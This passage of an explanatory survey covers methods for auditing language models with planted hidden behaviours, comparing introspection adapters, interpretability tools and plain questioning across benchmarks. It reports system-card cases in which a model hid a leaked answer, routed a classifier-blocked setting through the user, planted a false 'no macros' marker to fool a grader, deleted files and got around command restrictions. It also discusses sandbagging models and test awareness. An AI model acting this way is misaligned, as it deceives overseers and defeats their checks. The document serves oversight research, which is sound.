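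Another approach is to train the target to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these models describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new model fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B.

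AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs with the adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected the benchmark, and text completion now scores 58.0 percent, so the adapter's lead may have nearly disappeared.

The adapter also raised false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues report that it tends to make models claim behaviours from the adapter's training data, especially when they add it to the original Llama. On Cedar and Oak, the two sandbaggers that the human team struggled with, 33.0 percent of answers mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor could treat the higher rate as a reason to investigate, but a single such answer would be weak evidence.

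### How the 2025 result fits with AuditBench

AuditBench can't rank most of the methods that have no counterpart in red teaming, because none of its 13 configurations includes model diffing, search or attribution over training data, or noise injection. Other researchers have since tried diffing on the AuditBench models, but not alongside the benchmark's own tools under the same conditions. AuditBench does compare black-box methods with versions of SAE inspection and steering.

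This explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2025 result. Anthropic's agent could search the training data, which AuditBench's investigator could not. The SAEs also differed. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the invented documents, like the one the human teams had, but failed with one trained without them. AuditBench uses Goodfire's general-purpose SAE. An SAE trained on the target's own data may work partly as an indirect way to search that data.

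Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by replaying the chocolate game with an SAE and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. They trained both on general text that didn't include the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the published game. AI investigators start each run with no memory of earlier runs, but a description of the game in their training data can still reveal the answer.

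To win, the investigator had to establish that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The SAE did not reliably help investigators, whether or not they had access to the training data. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no clear feature for the idea of reward-model errors. Investigators with the natural-language autoencoder could find the root cause without the training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the target's activations, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models.

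The autoencoder began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some information from the invented documents. When its descriptions named the fictional study behind those documents, the information may have come from the weights instead of the activation being described. Either source would be useful to an auditor, because both come from the target. The researchers had also changed the 2025 grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the success rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. When autoencoders read a later layer, their descriptions mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

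Searching the training data was still very effective when investigators searched in the right place. They did better with only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, than with all of the training data. When they had all of it, they assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

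The autoencoder helped investigators connect the target's habits to a cause, but it did not help them find many more habits. Shenoy and colleagues found the opposite with their adapter on the open replica of the chocolate model. The replica's answers acknowledged 16 of its 52 preferences with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned trying to score well with reward models. An auditor might therefore want both kinds of tool, one to list the habits and another to look for what they have in common.

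### When the target model distorts the test

Repeating a test 896 times doesn't correct for flaws in the target models. After running the first version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models kept writing after their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3 percent of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with KTO models. On average, 11.2 percent of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Investigators testing these models may have gotten some user persona sampling without asking for it.

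The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent. They also checked three of the retrained models for other damage, and these kept 95.4 percent of the original Llama's performance at following instructions. But the models sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts, and an investigator could mistake these side effects for the planted behaviour.

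A target may also show its planted behaviour too rarely for anyone to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues made from Qwen3-14B. Seven passed by showing the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. The success rates for AuditBench's tools come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

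*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) examined how side effects of training influence the results of an audit. An older set of models, which decide whether to buy a car by a hidden rule, had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". One of them gave no reasons even when asked to explain its decision. A black-box auditor would do badly on that model, but only because training had damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation.

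Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, aiming to do less damage. Some models were more likely to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on the reasoning, so that any explanation would resemble what the original model might have written.

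An AI investigator examined 163 of these models, starting with ten examples of each model's biased answers. It had 15 turns per model to work out the bias, and another model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. In some runs, the investigator could also use two turns to examine the output of an SAE, honesty steering or a method similar to the logit lens.

Black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning when it chose the biased answer. Some models gave the patient's race, sex or age as a reason, so an investigator could find the bias largely by reading their reasoning. Part of the correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since investigators found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. But the correlation suggests that questioning works well on these models largely because they explain themselves.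 Wang and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide anything, and a model that had learned to leave the bias out of its reasoning would probably be much harder to audit this way.

All three white-box tools improved the investigator's conclusions about racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the investigator's score on age bias by 0.21.

Damage to a model also had inconsistent effects. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge showed more signs of the bias in their reasoning and activations. But among models with the bias about women, those that kept more of their conversational ability showed fewer signs of it in their activations. Testing an auditing tool on a damaged model can therefore make the tool look better or worse than it would on an undamaged one.

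Wang and colleagues recommend partly undoing the fine-tuning, by taking a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

For one model with the age bias, a q of 0.8 left the rate of biased answers almost unchanged and brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original model's. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the model to be a useful target.

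## Tests of whether internal access adds anything to questioning

Suppose an investigator uses an SAE to discover that a model adds chocolate to its recipes. If asking for a few recipes would have revealed this too, the discovery isn't evidence that reading activations helped. Most of the comparisons so far don't rule this out, because investigators could question the models freely and some models described themselves more readily than others. On AuditBench, the best tools were better methods of questioning the model.

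Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To avoid it, they built a benchmark that controls how much a model's own explanations reveal and how many of its answers an investigator sees.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models decided whether to buy a car, others whether to watch a film or whether a request violated a policy. Every case had ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. Each rule was a random decision tree that used between one and four of these fields. A two-field rule might be to buy a used car if it costs under $30,000 and a new one if it costs under $60,000.

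A third of the models learned to give a truthful reason after each decision, naming the fields and values behind it. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a second rule that used none of the same fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

The investigator received ten random cases with the model's answers and, in most versions, the output of one tool for the same cases. It could not choose its own questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other cases. To obtain an explanation, the researchers prefilled the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the model's decisions.

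| Added to the ten answers | Truthful models | Models with no explanation | Untruthful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| SAE | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

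The margin of error is about two points. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit, including circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another from the prompt to the answer.

The gradient methods start from the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" and measure how strongly it responds to small changes in each token of the prompt. With e for the vector that represents a token at the network's input, the plain version is:

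importance of a field = sum over its tokens of ‖∂(yes logit − no logit) / ∂e‖

Relevance patching, or RelP, uses a modified version of this calculation. One model bought only used cars. In one case, RelP scored "condition" at 7.85, "price" at 6.82 and "colour" at 0.91, so the right field narrowly came first.

RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues measured how well investigators found the fields with an F1 score, which is high only if the investigator names most of the relevant fields and few irrelevant ones. For models with no explanation, RelP raised the F1 score from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. To predict decisions, an investigator who knows that price matters still has to work out the price limit from ten examples. RelP's advantage in predicting decisions grew to about ten points when investigators had only three examples.

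The researchers also tested a simple program that had no access to the models' internals. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that agreed with all ten answers, and had them vote on each new case. It scored 76.3, 77.1 and 78.5 percent on the three groups, about the same as plain gradients. The program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which an auditor would not know about a real model. Still, its success means the ten answers contained information GPT-5.1 had missed, so the gradient methods may have helped partly by drawing attention to it. The F1 scores are better evidence that gradients revealed something new, since the program reached an F1 score of only 68.0 percent for models with no explanation.

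### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions. Let D be the ten cases and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given information. Then:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

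The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If W contains only information they already have, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction.

For example, suppose that without the tool, "yes" has a probability of 70 percent in every case. Always predicting "yes" is then right 70 percent of the time. If the tool separates the cases into two equal groups, with probabilities of 95 and 45 percent, the best prediction for the second group becomes "no". Accuracy rises to 75 percent, the average of 95 and 55. If the probabilities were 90 and 50 percent instead, the tool would still provide information, but accuracy would stay at 70 percent because "no" would not be a better prediction than "yes" in either group.

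Accuracy can't rise by more than the average change in these probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit on that change based on the amount of information. This limit can be far above the actual gain. In the example with 95 and 45 percent, the limit is about 29 points and the actual gain is 5.

The limit applies to a perfect predictor, but real investigators overlook things. A tool that provides no new information could still help them by presenting the old information more clearly. An improvement in an auditing exercise therefore doesn't prove that the tool provided information that questioning could not have revealed.

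### Why most of the tools failed

To find out what the tools were responding to, the researchers examined the importance scores each tool gave to five fields in the car models. If a tool reveals how the model decides, a field's score should depend on whether the model's rule uses that field. If the score depends mainly on which field it is, the tool is only describing the task.

| Method | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
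|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 0.2% |

In the last SAE version, feature labels mentioned a car's condition an average of 123 times per case when the rule used condition and 110 times when it didn't. No label mentioned colour, even in models that decided by colour. A feature for BMWs is active whenever the car is a BMW, which the investigator can already see in the prompt.

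Better use of the same tools helped little. The researchers had the coding agent Claude Code try to improve the investigator for about 25 hours. It tested 78 versions, including some that used SAE features or attention weights, but found no new source of useful information. The best version combined RelP with better prompts and checks, and beat RelP alone by only one or two points.

Gradients, like OpenAI's method for ranking SAE features, require the auditor to already know which behaviour to explain, a limitation this benchmark also hides.

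Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on such simple rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. But the benchmark may be unusually hard for SAEs. Many successful detections on other model organisms depended on finding a subject unrelated to the prompt, such as cakes in the activations for text about something else. A car-buying model would be expected to represent cars, so nothing in a list of its features looks out of place.

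### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Most faults in released models may also be hard to spot this way. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on behaviour that arose naturally. All four researchers had helped develop one of those tools, activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders.

A system called CHIVE finds unexpected behaviour and investigates its causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused the error.

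CHIVE samples 30 answers to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 percent of them. It then tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers for each edit, while another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.

From each investigation, the researchers selected up to two edits that changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and two that changed it by no more than 15. The ineffective edits were plausible decoys because Opus had considered them worth trying. The researchers dropped cases with vague causes, effects they could not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 edits for Gemma.

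The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. In some runs, it could also send up to five requests to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen effective edit than to a randomly chosen ineffective one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

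| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini much worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with a reasoning model, and without filtering the edits. Allowing Opus between two and ten requests, or varying how many tokens it could examine at once, changed its score by no more than 0.012. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without any improvement.

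### Why activation readings did not help

The tools usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues found the cause stated explicitly in the autoencoder's output for only three of 479 effective edits. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of effective edits and 30 percent of ineffective ones, so they carried some information. But nearly all of that information was already in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-based prediction raised the score by just 0.001.

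Some readings were misleading. Gemma once had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals when the user hadn't named a streamer, and it chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

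Readings could also help by showing that something was missing. Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. The predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 50 to 25 percent, and the edit had no effect.

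But the tools made the predictor more likely to answer "no effect", even when this was wrong. With the autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on ineffective edits and fell from 73 to 63 percent on effective ones.

The test covers only part of what an auditor might do with access to a model's internals. The researchers did not allow steering or other interventions, because these could come close to running the edit itself, and they did not test gradient methods, which had done best in Pando. They also could not tell how high a perfect predictor would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Every behaviour in the test had a cause that someone could check by changing the prompt, but auditors need internal tools most when no such check is available.

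Supporters of these tools often say they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published examples in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored an incorrect result from a code tool because it had already worked out the answer. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every example, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. But an auditor might still get many of the same hypotheses much more cheaply by describing the behaviour to a chatbot.

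The researchers also tested whether a model has useful access to its own internals. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. Earlier work with the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on the narrower task of predicting whether a hint had changed an answer.

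### What the tools added in a system card

Developers also use these tools on models whose faults they don't know in advance. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes misconduct by early versions of the model during training and internal use. Researchers examined the model's activations with an SAE and a verbalizer, the part of a natural-language autoencoder that describes activations in words. The table separates what they could read in the transcript from what appeared only in the activation readings.

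| Case | Transcript | Activation readings only |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | While debugging, the model accidentally found an answer it had instructions not to look up. It submitted the answer and wrote that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". | No worrying features during the search that exposed the answer. When the model said this was unintentional, a feature for rationalising theft was active. |
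| Blocked permission | A safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script. The model agreed with this decision, then planned to have the user add the setting instead. | Features for evasion and secrecy, but descriptions of the workaround as legitimate. |
| False marker | The user asked for a solution without macros. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True. | Descriptions of misleading an automated grader. |

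In the first case, the transcript alone establishes that the model hid what it had done. The SAE readings mainly support the view that it found the answer by accident. This evidence is weak because it rests on the absence of suspicious features, which an SAE can miss.

The two tools seem to disagree about the blocked permission. Anthropic's explanation is that the model recognised that it was getting around a check but didn't think this was wrong. In a blog post about the CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a finding is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the workaround illegitimate. An auditor would have to test this causal claim, perhaps by stating in the prompt that workarounds are forbidden too.

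Of the three cases, the false marker is the strongest evidence for the internal tools, because the model never mentioned a grader. But an unused variable falsely indicating that no macros were used must be there for someone or something to read, and an automated checker is an obvious guess. Anthropic did not test whether the model's internal references to a grader affected what it did.

In a similar case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10 percent of tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. But the system prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, so a reader of the transcript could have suspected the same motive.

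### Readings that led to experiments

Anthropic combined activation readings with steering to study coding sessions in which the model had done serious damage, such as deleting files without permission. It restarted the sessions from just before the damage. Steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, activations linked to positive emotions also tended to be higher before destructive actions. Few people reading the transcripts would have thought to test for this link. The researchers had tried many directions, though, so some of the effects may be smaller than they first appeared.

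Another experiment showed that an active feature can mislead an auditor into assuming that it encourages the behavior it accompanies. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Both strengthening and suppressing the feature reduced this searching. Strengthening it made the model more likely to refuse to continue, while suppressing it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means.

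### When detecting an internal state is useful

Karvonen and colleagues still think activation tools are valuable, although they recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. Detecting an internal state can be useful even if nobody knows whether it changed the model's behaviour. If a model recognises many of a developer's tests, for example, the developer has a reason to make them more realistic before relying on the results.

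Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for such recognition in Mythos Preview, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It found signs of test awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in the remaining scenarios, and in most of those turns the model had not mentioned a test. In one scenario, a user tried to get the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's descriptions identified the conversation as a safety evaluation. The transcript alone does not show whether the model believed the uranium was real.

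For comparison, only about 0.3 percent of the model's turns in real coding sessions showed signs of test awareness. But a uranium shop looks more like a test than routine coding does, and the verbalizer's output might reflect that resemblance in the text rather than test awareness in the model. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so Anthropic gave more weight to cases that both flagged.

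When Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from test awareness, as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was that the model cooperated more with misuse. That evidence comes from an intervention, not from the readings alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published after the CHIVE results, places the white-box analyses in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is.

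Readings of concealment are harder to interpret because researchers often take them after the model has acted. Karvonen and colleagues note that a representation of past deception may differ greatly from an intention to deceive. A model that has just deleted a file might represent the deletion as suspicious without having planned to hide anything.

Activation readings can also help auditors decide which transcripts to read. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which selected features were unusually active, grouped them with Claude's help, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files with the grading criteria, and in another it got around a restriction on running commands. Anyone who read these transcripts could have noticed the problem, but people can read only a small share of what a model produces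 in training.

This kind of screening still takes a lot of sorting. In June 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reported that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many about syntax or word choice. Its researchers have experimented with averaging activations over a whole turn before passing them to an SAE. A language model could also screen the transcripts by reading them, but Karvonen and colleagues say most case studies in system cards don't compare the two methods.
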